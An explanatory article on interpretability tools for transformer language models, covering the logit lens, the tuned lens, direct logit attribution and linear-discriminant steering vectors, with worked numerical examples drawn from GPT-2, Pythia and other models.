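# Reading Language Model Behaviour from Activations: The Logit Lens and Linear-Discriminant Bias Vectors

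## Activations, output scores and directions

A language model takes text and returns a probability for each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that might come next. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token in the text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability call these lists activations and use them to try to work out how the model arrives at its output. Two of their simpler tools are the logit lens and the linear discriminant.

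The logit lens, introduced in 2020, applies the model's own output step to activations from earlier layers, which gives a ranked list of tokens for each layer. A linear discriminant is a direction that separates the activations of two behaviours, such as honest answers and lies. A researcher can use that direction to score activations, or add it to them to push the model towards one of the behaviours. Both tools rely on a few facts about the transformer, the design used in GPT-2 in 2019 and most leading language models since.

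### From token to prediction

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Its largest version has 48 layers, activations of 1,600 numbers each, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). Common words are usually single tokens, while rare words are split into several.

When GPT-2 processes the text "The capital of France is", it takes the starting vector for the last token, "is", from that token's row in the embedding matrix, which has 50,257 rows of 1,600 numbers. It then adds a vector that encodes the token's position in the text. Newer models typically apply position inside the attention computation instead, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains.

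The vector passes through the 48 layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, brings in information from other positions. It computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, transforms their activations, and sums the results according to the weights. This is how "France" can affect the vector at "is". The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to make it wider, applies a non-linear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to bring it back to 1,600 numbers.

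Neither part replaces the vector; the model adds each output to what was already there. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out the steps, which for one layer come to:

m = x + Attention(norm(x), earlier positions)

x′ = m + MLP(norm(m))

The vector x enters the layer and x′ leaves it. The "norm" is layer normalisation, which keeps the vector's 1,600 numbers in a workable range. It subtracts their average, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies and shifts the results by constants learned in training. Some newer models, including Llama 2, skip the subtraction.

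The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. In the largest GPT-2, it is a starting vector plus 96 additions. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The logit lens simply applies the output step to this vector early, for example after layer 20, which is possible because the vector has the same number of entries throughout.

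After layer 48, the model normalises the vector one last time and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column of 1,600 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The result is 50,257 scores, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With only three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding ten to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between the logits. The program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next one.

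The final vector is a sum, so each logit is too. Ferrando and colleagues show that a token's logit can be split into contributions from the embedding, every attention part and every MLP. The split is exact for the matrix multiplication. The final normalisation complicates it slightly because its divisor depends on the whole vector, so analysts usually hold that divisor fixed.

### Directions in activation space

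There is no particular reason to expect each of the 1,600 numbers in the residual stream to mean something on its own, such as number 731 meaning "is about France". Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The individual coordinates are in that sense arbitrary, so researchers look for directions, which can combine all the coordinates in any proportion.

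A direction is also a list of 1,600 numbers. The dot product measures how far an activation lies along a direction. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. When the direction has length 1, the result is the activation's projection onto it. In two dimensions, the activation (3, 4) has a dot product of 5 with the direction (0.6, 0.8), and of 0 with the direction (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to the activation. A logit is the dot product of the normalised final activation with one token's column in the unembedding matrix.

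The idea that models store concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it is older than transformers. In word vectors from 2013, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as though a single offset represented gender. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis as the claim that an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present.

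How well the linear representation hypothesis holds depends heavily on what is tested. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one popular set of word vectors scored 75% on analogy tests of the king-and-queen type but under 30% on a larger benchmark. The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses has a direction, from a weak version, in which some do. The strong version looks false, because some models represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Whether this counts against linearity depends partly on how it is defined, since *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) notes that a circle still fits in a flat two-dimensional subspace. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample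 can be dismissed as a feature it doesn't cover.

It is better to ask whether a particular feature is linear in a particular place. The survey's best example is a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues of a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games. They used linear probes, classifiers that predict a label from activations, to identify what was on each square. Probes for black against white were only 62–75% accurate. When the researchers changed only the labels, to "my piece" and "your piece", accuracy reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

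Lee and colleagues want anyone who claims that a model represents a feature linearly to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset. By their definition, a model represents a feature linearly at a layer if a linear function of the activation there predicts the feature with an average error below a stated tolerance. Whether the model uses the feature is a separate question, because the function can predict the feature from information that plays no part in the output. Testing for use requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes in the corresponding way.

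The evidence that behaviours have linear representations is fairly encouraging. The survey lists sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, honesty and refusal among the features reported to have them, each in specific models. However, the mathematical arguments for why directions should appear cover only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest ones in the middle layers, and there is no settled explanation for this. One study of several behaviours, including sycophancy and truthfulness, got its best results at layer 15 of 28.

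### Predictions and behaviours

A next-token prediction is a set of 50,257 probabilities for one position in the text. Lying and flattery extend over a sentence or a whole conversation, and whether a given token belongs to a lie depends on what came before it. The answer "Paris", for example, can be true or false depending on the question. A flattering reply might open with "Great", "Your" or "I". The vocabulary contains the word "lie", but a model can produce a lie without giving that word a high score.

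Attempts to find the directions face the same difficulty. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) criticises earlier methods because they needed pairs of single tokens that differ only in the concept being studied, which leaves out the broader context. "King" and "queen" work for gender, but it is hard to think of a similar pair for flattery.

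Prediction and behaviour also call for different measurements. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025) measures both. To test predictions, it adds a "weddings" vector to GPT-2's activations and compares the probabilities of about 500,000 tokens with and without the vector. The tokens whose probabilities rose most, on average, were mainly wedding-related. To test behaviour, it generates 1,000 completions for each of a range of topics and uses GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each completion is about the topic. One would expect the two measurements to agree for weddings, which have their own vocabulary, but there is much less reason to expect agreement for lying.

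### Three meanings of "bias"

In everyday speech, bias means prejudice. Google's glossary of machine-learning terms defines it as stereotyping or favouritism towards some people or groups over others, and distinguishes this from the bias term in a model.

The bias term is a constant. In the equation of a straight line, y = wx + b, it is the b, which shifts the line up or down whatever the value of x. Neural networks have many such constants, often in the form of vectors. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the output of an MLP in a form equivalent to

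W₂ σ(W₁a + b₁) + b₂

where a is the input, W₁ and W₂ are matrices, and σ is the non-linear function. The vector b₂ is the same for every token of every text. Training sets its value, and the model then adds it to the residual stream each time the layer runs.

A researcher can also add a constant vector of their own to the activations of a trained model. Adding it after a given layer at every position has the same effect as editing that layer's b₂. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* compares its vectors to "virtual bias terms", although its method adds them at only some positions. "Bias" in "bias vector" means this kind of added constant, not prejudice, though someone may use such a vector to reduce a model's prejudice. Most papers call these vectors steering vectors.

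A linear discriminant combines a direction w with a threshold. For an activation h it gives the score

s = w·h + b

and assigns h to one class if s is positive and to the other if it is negative. The b here is a single number that sets the threshold. The simplest choice of w is the average activation of one class minus that of the other; linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also corrects for how the activations spread within each class.

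A linear-discriminant bias vector is the same w in a second role. Instead of taking a dot product with it, the researcher adds it:

h′ = h + αw

where the number α sets the strength. The name simply describes the construction. It is not an established term, and the literature on steering vectors is the place to look for examples.

Adding αw to an activation, with α positive, always raises the discriminant's score by α times the squared length of w. This is true even of a useless discriminant, so only an experiment can show whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

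Yao and colleagues give a deeper reason for caution. A vector used to read activations and a vector added to them are different mathematical objects, even when they consist of the same numbers. If someone rewrites a model so that the first coordinate of every activation doubles, and adjusts the later weights to keep the outputs the same, the first entry of a reading direction must be halved to give the same score, while the first entry of an added vector must be doubled to have the same effect. Two vectors that were identical can therefore become different even though the model's behaviour has not changed. Using a discriminant as a bias vector assumes, with no guarantee, that the direction that best distinguishes two behaviours will also move the model from one to the other.

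### Three measurements

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute it, we multiply each token's probability under the first distribution by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the token's probability under the second, then add up the results. The divergence is zero only when the distributions match, and swapping them usually changes its value.

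A token's rank is its position in the vocabulary sorted from highest to lowest score. In GPT-2, rank 1 is the top prediction and rank 50,257 is the least likely token.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case (such as a lie) higher than a random negative one (such as an honest answer). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with an AUROC of 1 can still misclassify many cases if its threshold is in the wrong place.

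## How the logit lens works and what it showed in GPT-2

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. It is a single formula. For an activation h from any layer, it gives the probabilities

softmax(W_U · norm(h))

where norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. If h comes from the last layer, the result is the model's actual output. When nostalgebraist tried the formula on GPT-2's other layers, many of the results made sense too. A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an older language model, had introduced essentially the same technique a few months earlier.

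Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show what the formula leaves out. The model's actual output is

softmax(W_U · norm(h + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ))

where u₁ to uₙ are the vectors that the remaining layers add. The logit lens sets all of these to zero. A reading after layer 20 of the largest GPT-2 is therefore exactly what the model would output if someone deleted its last 28 layers. Training never rewards sensible output from such a cut-down model, since it only scores the predictions that come out of layer 48. There was no guarantee that the earlier readings would mean anything.

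### From activations to plots

To use the lens, a researcher runs the model once on a text, stores the residual stream after each layer at each token position, and applies the formula to every stored vector. The method needs no training and does not change the model's weights. In the largest GPT-2, ten tokens of text produce 480 vectors and about 24 million logits, so most of the remaining work is summarising the results.

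The plots in *interpreting GPT* are grids, with the text along the bottom and the layers up the side. In the simplest version, each cell shows the top-ranked token at that layer and position. GPT-2 predicts the next token at every position, so the column above "175" shows candidates for the token after "175".

The top token is only one of 50,257 tokens, so a second version of the plot shows, for each layer, the rank of the full model's final prediction. This reveals cases where the eventual answer is already in third or tenth place. A third version shows the KL divergence between the final distribution and each layer's distribution, which takes every token into account.

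Researchers still use much the same summaries. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) records the top token and the KL divergence at each layer, along with a "settling depth", the earliest layer from which the top token remains the same as the final one. The definition requires the match to last because a token can reach first place, lose it, and regain it later.

Implementations differ in how they normalise activations. The formula above uses the whole final normalisation, including its learned constants. The original plots used activations after layer normalisation but without the learned constants, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the formula with no normalisation. Dividing an activation by a positive number changes how spread out the probabilities are but not the ranking of the tokens, whereas the learned constants can change the ranking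 because they stretch some coordinates more than others. Two logit lens plots of the same text may therefore differ slightly.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "million", "billion" and a comma, and each of its activations is a pair of numbers. The tokens' vectors in the unembedding matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) respectively. The model has no normalisation, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Its input is "a model with 175".

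After an early layer, the activation is (2, 1). Its dot products with the three token vectors (the logits) are 2, 1 and −3, and softmax turns these into 73% for "million", 27% for "billion" and 0.5% for the comma. After a later layer, the activation is (1, 3). The logits are now 1, 3 and −4, which softmax turns into 12% for "million", 88% for "billion" and 0.1% for the comma.

In a plot of top tokens, the early cell would contain "million" and the later one "billion". In a plot of ranks, "billion" would go from second to first. The KL divergence is 0.83 from the later distribution to the early one and 1.01 in the other direction.

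Normalisation would change the percentages. If it halved the early activation to (1, 0.5), "million" would drop from 73% to 59% but still rank first.

### Early guesses in GPT-2

The main example in *interpreting GPT* is a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "GPT-3, an", the top token in some intermediate layers was "enormous" or "massive". After "an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" (making "autoreceptor") before the model reached the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top token was "million" at first and a comma at the end, but the correct token was "billion". The lens shows how the model reaches its own prediction, whether or not that prediction is right.

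Nostalgebraist described readings that generally improved across the layers. The earliest were sometimes nonsense, the next were shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and later ones were better guesses, though some of these phases were sometimes missing. By the middle layers, the model's final answer was often near the top of the ranking, even if it wasn't yet first.

This was an impression from a handful of passages. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the post gave no quantitative evidence that later layers refine earlier guesses.

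*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a 2026 blog post by a self-described beginner, gives some rough numbers for GPT-2. On 60 test prompts, the median rank of the model's final answer stayed between 1 and 43 at all 11 layers measured in the smallest GPT-2. This seems to support the claim about high rankings and even extend it to the early layers.

However, the model's output step adds a fixed amount to each token's score regardless of the text, and this amount tends to be higher for common tokens. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a reading can score well without containing much information about the passage. Subtracting these amounts moved the median rank at the earliest layer from 43 to 910, which is much less impressive but still in the top 2% of the vocabulary.

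Gupta and colleagues tested refinement on a larger scale, using the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. They gave four models, including the largest GPT-2, passages from Wikipedia that stopped at random points. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, the ten most common tokens in the language made up over 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only 33% of the final ones. Later layers changed almost 80% of those early predictions. The largest GPT-2 showed a similar trend. Gupta and colleagues argue that a common token is the best guess before the model has gathered much context.

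They also found that the final answer first reached rank 1 at around layer 5 in Pythia-6.9B for determiners such as "the", compared with around layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. When the answer to a factual question was three tokens long, such as "New York City", the first token emerged at around layer 27 on average, the second at 20 and the third at 12. This makes sense because "City" is easy to predict once the text contains "New York".

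The evidence for refinement is therefore good, but the content of the earliest guesses depends on which lens is used. Common tokens dominate the early layers under the tuned lens but not under the plain logit lens. To check whether the tuned lens's training caused this, Gupta and colleagues retrained it with a thousand times fewer updates for the most common token, and that token still dominated. Nonsense in an early logit lens reading may be due more to the lens than to GPT-2.

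### Repeated words

Refinement was not always gradual. One of nostalgebraist's test texts explains that people who say "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter, then continues "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 predicted the obvious next word, "plasma", but the word ranked poorly until the very last layers. In another example, the same text repeated over and over, but the lower half of the network showed no sign of the pattern even after several repetitions.

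This puzzled nostalgebraist, who admitted he had no idea how the model did it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the late jump as a more general feature of tasks where the model has to continue a repeated sequence. In these tasks, the early and middle layers may spread their probability thinly, with the prediction appearing only in the last few layers.

A circuit that researchers later found in a toy model suggests a possible explanation. Rai and colleagues describe it as using two attention heads, which are parts of the attention step that run in parallel. One head records the previous token at each position. The other finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

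If GPT-2 does something similar here, "plasma" stays in the activations at its original position until an attention head copies it to "say", and the lens applied at "say" would not show it before then. The plots alone can't confirm this, because they show when a word appears in the ranking but not which component put it there.

The example also shows that a word's absence from the lens's output is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that a model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token, and that later layers may overwrite a token that does appear.

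Logit lens plots are easy to produce but much harder to learn from. In 2022 one blogger put logit lens plots of a Harry Potter passage next to plots of the most important neurons. The lens plots had a dark patch below each "Dursley", perhaps because the name was surprising, but the blogger admitted they could offer little interpretation.

Lincroft and colleagues saw something similar when they taught 13 philosophy graduate students to use the lens on a newer model. Nine of the ten who finished the exercise found potentially interesting behaviour on their own prompts, but they struggled to design experiments to test whether it was a general trend.

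### Did GPT-2 discard its input?

The most surprising claim in *interpreting GPT* was that GPT-2 discards the input token almost immediately. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so applying the lens to a token's original embedding compares it with every token's embedding, including its own. A commenter on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a later blog post, reports that the top result is nearly always the input token.

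The KL divergence from the final output fell sharply after the first layer and then declined smoothly. Nostalgebraist had expected the early layers to resemble the input and the late ones to resemble the output, with a gradual change in between. He concluded that the model immediately converts its input into a prediction and improves it over the remaining layers.

A commenter called Gurkenglas objected that KL divergence is not a distance. It depends on the order of the two distributions, and it violates the triangle inequality, so the divergence from one distribution to another can be larger than the sum of the divergences through a third.

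If three coins land heads 50%, 90% and 99% of the time, the divergence from the first to the third is 1.61, but the divergences from the first to the second and from the second to the third are only 0.51 and 0.14. A sharp fall in the divergence from the output therefore doesn't show that a layer has moved far from the input, because the layer could be close to both the input and the output.

The original plot is also hard to trust because it uses KL divergence, which becomes very large when the second distribution gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the first. The reading from the raw embedding puts nearly all its probability on the input token, which is rarely a plausible next token, so the bottom row would stand out whatever the first layer did.

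In response, nostalgebraist added plots that used the input as the reference. These still showed a jump after the first layer, but a far smaller one. The input token usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands in later layers, which is fairly high for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The first "plasma" in the earlier example was particularly well preserved.

He guessed that the model preserves rare tokens so that it can copy them later, but he noticed that "G" and "PT" were not well preserved at the first mention of "GPT". Rarity also cannot be the whole explanation, because three commas in the same passage had very different rankings.

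Even the new plots only measure how far an activation points towards the input token's vector in the unembedding matrix. The model could store the token's identity in some other direction. Another commenter suggested a better test: training a linear model to recover the input token from each layer's activations. If the linear model succeeded, the activations would still contain the token's identity, however low the token ranked.

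Commenters have also offered less dramatic explanations for the jump. One noted that an embedding is already a kind of prediction based on a single token, and that attention first brings in the rest of the text in the first layer, so a large improvement there is to be expected. A comment on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* suggests that the first MLP in GPT-2 is practically part of the embedding. If so, the jump comes from the model finishing its preparation of the input.

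After the first layer, the input token is rarely at the top of the ranking, but given these objections, this does not show that GPT-2 discards its input.

### Why the lens works at all

Nostalgebraist raised a serious objection to his own method. A model could do the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the activation. No information would be lost and the output could be identical, but the lens would return gibberish.

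The logit lens becomes unreliable when the model uses different coordinates at different layers. Elhage and colleagues showed that rotating the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, is harmless. The lens still works in that case because the unembedding matrix rotates too.

In the three-token example, suppose the model rotated its early activation by 180 degrees, from (2, 1) to (−2, −1), and a later layer reversed the rotation. The final prediction would be the same, but the lens applied to the early activation would give the comma a probability of 98% instead of 0.5%.

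The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 wouldn't do this. The first is the residual connection. Each layer only adds to the activation, so a layer that learns nothing leaves it in the same coordinates. To rotate an activation x by 180 degrees, a layer would have to add −2x. A model can learn to do that, but training wouldn't favour it unless it lowered the loss.

The other reason is weight decay, a common training technique that penalises each weight in proportion to its square. This favours many small changes over a few large ones. As a rough illustration, one change of size 12 adds 144 to the penalty, while twelve changes of size 1 add only 12 in total. The model should therefore move towards its prediction gradually, in coordinates that stay roughly the same.

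This account plausibly explains why rotation is unlikely, but it doesn't rule rotation out. The post contains no comparison of models trained with and without weight decay. Nostalgebraist also thought the account didn't predict the jump after the first layer, although that looks like a smaller problem after the correction.

Belrose and colleagues provide some better evidence, based on an argument that other researchers had made about image classifiers. Let L(h) be the model's prediction error when the output step runs directly on h. Then, approximately,

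L(final activation) ≈ L(h) + the sum of uⱼ · gⱼ over the remaining layers

where uⱼ is what layer j adds and gⱼ is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest at that layer. Training reduces the error on the left. One way to do this is to make each uⱼ point against its gradient, so that every layer improves the prediction a little. A logit lens reading would then get better with depth.

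They tested this on Pythia-6.9B by measuring the cosine similarity between each layer's addition and the gradient. This is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1, so it is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was negative at least 95% of the time in every layer, as expected from the argument. It was small, never exceeding 0.05 in size, but random vectors of the same length gave values far closer to zero.

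So the layers tend to improve the prediction progressively. But a cosine of 0.05 means only 0.25% of the squared length of a layer's addition lies along the gradient. The rest can carry other information, including information that only later layers use.

Residual connections make it possible for the logit lens to work, but they don't guarantee that it will. GPT-Neo, an open model family from 2021, also has them, yet the simple logit lens extracts little useful information from it.

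### Reading parts of a layer

Attention and the MLP each produce a vector of the same length as the residual stream, so we can also apply the lens to these vectors before the model adds them to the stream. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this direct logit attribution. Suppose a single layer in the three-token example changes the activation from (2, 1) to (1, 3), with attention adding (0, 1) and the MLP adding (−1, 1). The logits are as follows.

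| Vector | "million" | "billion" | comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation before the layer: (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Attention output: (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| MLP output: (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Activation after the layer: (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | −4 |

The first three rows add up to the last. Attention and the MLP each raise "billion" by 1, and the MLP also lowers "million" by 1.

This kind of reading shows changes in scores, not a prediction. The comma ranks second in the MLP's row, but the MLP leaves its score unchanged while lowering the score of "million". Applying softmax to the row would give percentages that look like a prediction, even though the model never uses the MLP output by itself.

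Normalising a component's output separately makes this worse, because it scales a tiny vector up to the same size as a large one. A component that adds almost nothing can then appear to strongly promote certain tokens.

Direct logit attribution also measures only direct effects on the output. If an attention head writes something that has no effect on the logits by itself but activates a later MLP, the method would assign that head a contribution of zero.

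An alternative is to read the whole residual stream at more points. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count characters, applies the lens just before attention and just before the MLP in each layer. Comparing neighbouring readings helps locate where the model suppresses the correct answer.

In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) tested how well the lens works on attention heads. They took 100 factual prompts that the second-smallest GPT-2 answered correctly, such as "The capital of Norway is". For each head, they compared the lens's 50 top-ranked tokens with the top 50 for the whole attention output, the layer's output and the model's final output.

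When the researchers applied the lens directly to the heads' raw outputs, they found no overlap. A head's raw output is a shorter vector, which the model multiplies by an output matrix before adding it to the residual stream. When they included this matrix, the overlap appeared and increased through most of the network. The lens therefore only makes sense for vectors already in the coordinates of the residual stream.

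Most of the overlap came from the few heads in each layer with the longest output vectors. This fits the concern about normalisation, since a word decoded from a very short output vector may be irrelevant to what the model does.

One example uses the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". The lens gave "Tokyo" a probability below 1% before one attention step and 25% after it. The top token was "Yamato", an old name for Japan, for one of the two largest heads and "cities" for the other. These readings are consistent with the model combining "Japanese" with "city" to get "Tokyo", but they don't test whether it did.

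In another example prompt, Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, so the correct completion is "Mary". In layer 10 of the smallest GPT-2, the top token for the attention output was "John", with "Mary" at about 2%. After the model added this output to the residual stream, "Mary" had almost 93%. A component's top token can therefore differ from the residual stream's top token after the component's output is added.

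The same layer has a head that gives "Mary" the lowest rank in the vocabulary. Earlier researchers had intervened on the model and found that this head lowers the score of the correct name. This agreement is more persuasive than the "Tokyo" story because the interventions didn't rely on the lens.

### Reading the weights

The logit lens can also be applied directly to a model's weights, without running any text through the model. In the MLP formula W₂ σ(W₁a + b₁) + b₂, each column of W₂ belongs to one neuron. When the neuron is active, the MLP multiplies that column by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the output. Each column has the same dimension as the residual stream, so a researcher can multiply it by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it would promote.

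McCormick (2025), who compared GPT-2's MLP neurons with its vocabulary, notes that the result is the same for every text because the weights are fixed. It shows what a neuron would add if it were active, but not when it is active or whether later layers cancel its effect. The sign of the multiplier also matters. Katz and Belinkov found a strongly active vector in an attention output matrix that had a negative multiplier, so it lowered the scores of the tokens that the lens listed for it.

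McCormick also had to filter the results, because the closest matches were often very common or very rare tokens. Filtering involves some judgment, and the filtered list may look more meaningful than the original.

Rai and colleagues describe how researchers have extended the method to the attention matrices and to the gradients that update an MLP during training. In each case the result is a ranked list of tokens that someone has to interpret. If the list contains "pancakes", "coffee" and "bread", a reader will probably label it "breakfast". Some researchers now save time by asking another language model to write these labels. But the label still describes only the list, and a separate experiment is needed to test whether the original model uses the vector for anything related to breakfast.

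## Where the logit lens breaks and how later lenses correct it

The logit lens assumes that an intermediate layer already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026). When this is false, the lens still returns a ranked list of tokens, and the list can look sensible.

In the three-token example, the early activation was (2, 1), and the lens assigned "million" a probability of 73%. If the model instead stores this activation rotated by 90 degrees, as (−1, 2), and a later layer rotates it back, the final prediction is unaffected, as with the earlier 180-degree rotation. But the logits at the early layer are now −1 for "million", 2 for "billion" and −1 for the comma, so the lens gives "billion" a probability of 91%. A researcher could not tell from the plot that the model was leaning towards "million".

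Real models change coordinates less neatly. Belrose and colleagues measured this change in Pythia-12B by comparing the covariance matrices of different layers. A covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The matrices became less similar as the distance between layers grew, which they call representational drift. The final layer's covariance often differed sharply even from that of the layers shortly before it. This is a problem for the logit lens because it reads every activation as if it came from the final layer.

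A few coordinates also varied far more than the rest. Two appeared at layer 4 of Pythia-12B and dominated the covariance, hiding the smoother drift. Such coordinates are unevenly spread across layers, so a reading can go wrong just because a layer lacks one.

### Failures on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. On GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist had so little success that he modified the lens to run each activation through the model's last layer before the output step. This only partly helped. On one passage, the modified lens produced no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

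The logit lens failed differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M, two open models from 2022. In more than half of their layers, the lens's top token was often the input token. In GPT-2, the input token fell down the ranking after the first layer, which is why nostalgebraist thought the model discarded it. The same reasoning would suggest that BLOOM keeps its input for most of the network. Both conclusions could be artifacts of the coordinates each model uses.

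Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens systematically favours some tokens. For each token, they averaged the lens's probability over a large amount of text, did the same for the model's final output, and computed the KL divergence between the two sets of averages, which would be zero for an unbiased lens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, using base-2 logarithms. Four bits means that the lens gives tokens about a sixteenth of the average probability that the final output gives them, taking a geometric mean weighted by the final output. By comparison, the same divergence between the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, which differ about 75-fold in size, is only 0.0068 bits.

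A bias this large makes it hard to interpret changes from layer to layer as the model updating its beliefs. Belrose and colleagues point out that a rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction, but anyone who knows the lens's bias can predict which tokens will gain probability by the last layer. A language model's layers don't have to behave like a rational agent, but a token may climb the ranking only because the lens's bias against it shrinks.

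### The tuned lens

The logit lens sets the remaining layers' additions to zero, which is a poor substitute if they are far from zero on average. Belrose and colleagues therefore add a constant vector b. To correct for drift, they also multiply the activation by a matrix A. The result is the tuned lens:

softmax(W_U · norm(A h + b))

Each layer has its own A and b, but every layer uses the model's own output step. For the largest GPT-2, each A has about 2.6 million entries, while giving each layer its own unembedding matrix would take about 80 million entries per layer. In the rotated example, A would reverse the 90-degree rotation, taking (−1, 2) back to (2, 1) and restoring the reading of 73% for "million".

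A starts as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, so the tuned lens starts close to the logit lens. Training then adjusts A and b, but not the model's weights, to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or roughly 65 million tokens. Where possible, they took the text from the model's validation set, which its developers had kept out of training. Fitting all the layers took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

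"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and lower perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, at every layer of the Pythia models. It also produced usable readings from BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A lens trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers, and it lost more accuracy where the two layers' activation covariances were less similar (the rank correlation was −0.78). This supports the idea that drift in the activations between layers was part of the logit lens's problem.

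A fine-tuned model doesn't necessarily need a new lens. Belrose and colleagues trained a tuned lens on LLaMA-13B and applied it to Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On a set of conversations, this lens matched Vicuna's final output about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) repeated one of its logit lens analyses with tuned lenses on 100 test prompts and found no sign that the choice of lens had a significant effect. This check was exploratory and used a single training run, but it suggests that the plain logit lens is sometimes good enough, even though tuned lenses give better predictions.

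Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the tuned lens relies on the same directions as the model. They searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's output the most. To remove a direction, they replaced an activation's value along it with the average value. They then removed the same directions from the model's activations. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

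Another experiment compared how the lens's probabilities and the model's probabilities shift when an activation is changed. At each layer of Pythia-160M, the researchers took the ten most influential directions and replaced the activation's values along them with values from a different text. The two shifts were more alike in later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

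### Reading ahead

The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so its readings may include information that the activation doesn't contain yet. Suppose that in the three-token example the later layers add (−1, 2) whatever the text. They turn the early activation (2, 1) into (1, 3), which gives "billion" 88%. Training would set b to (−1, 2), and the tuned lens would show "billion" at the early layer too. That reading correctly predicts the model's answer, but the early activation still favours "million".

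Belrose and colleagues train the lens to match the model's own output instead of the correct next token, so that training doesn't push it to learn facts the model lacks. This is a sensible precaution, but it also trains the lens to predict what later layers will do.

Even with the causal checks, a tuned lens could show an answer before the model has computed it. For example, a prompt might ask for the colour of a planet, and an early layer might hold a direction for "Mars" that later layers use to produce "red". A tuned lens could learn to turn the Mars direction straight into "red". The direction would pass both checks, because removing it would make "red" less likely in the lens's output and in the model's. But a plot would show "red" at a layer where the model had only computed "Mars".

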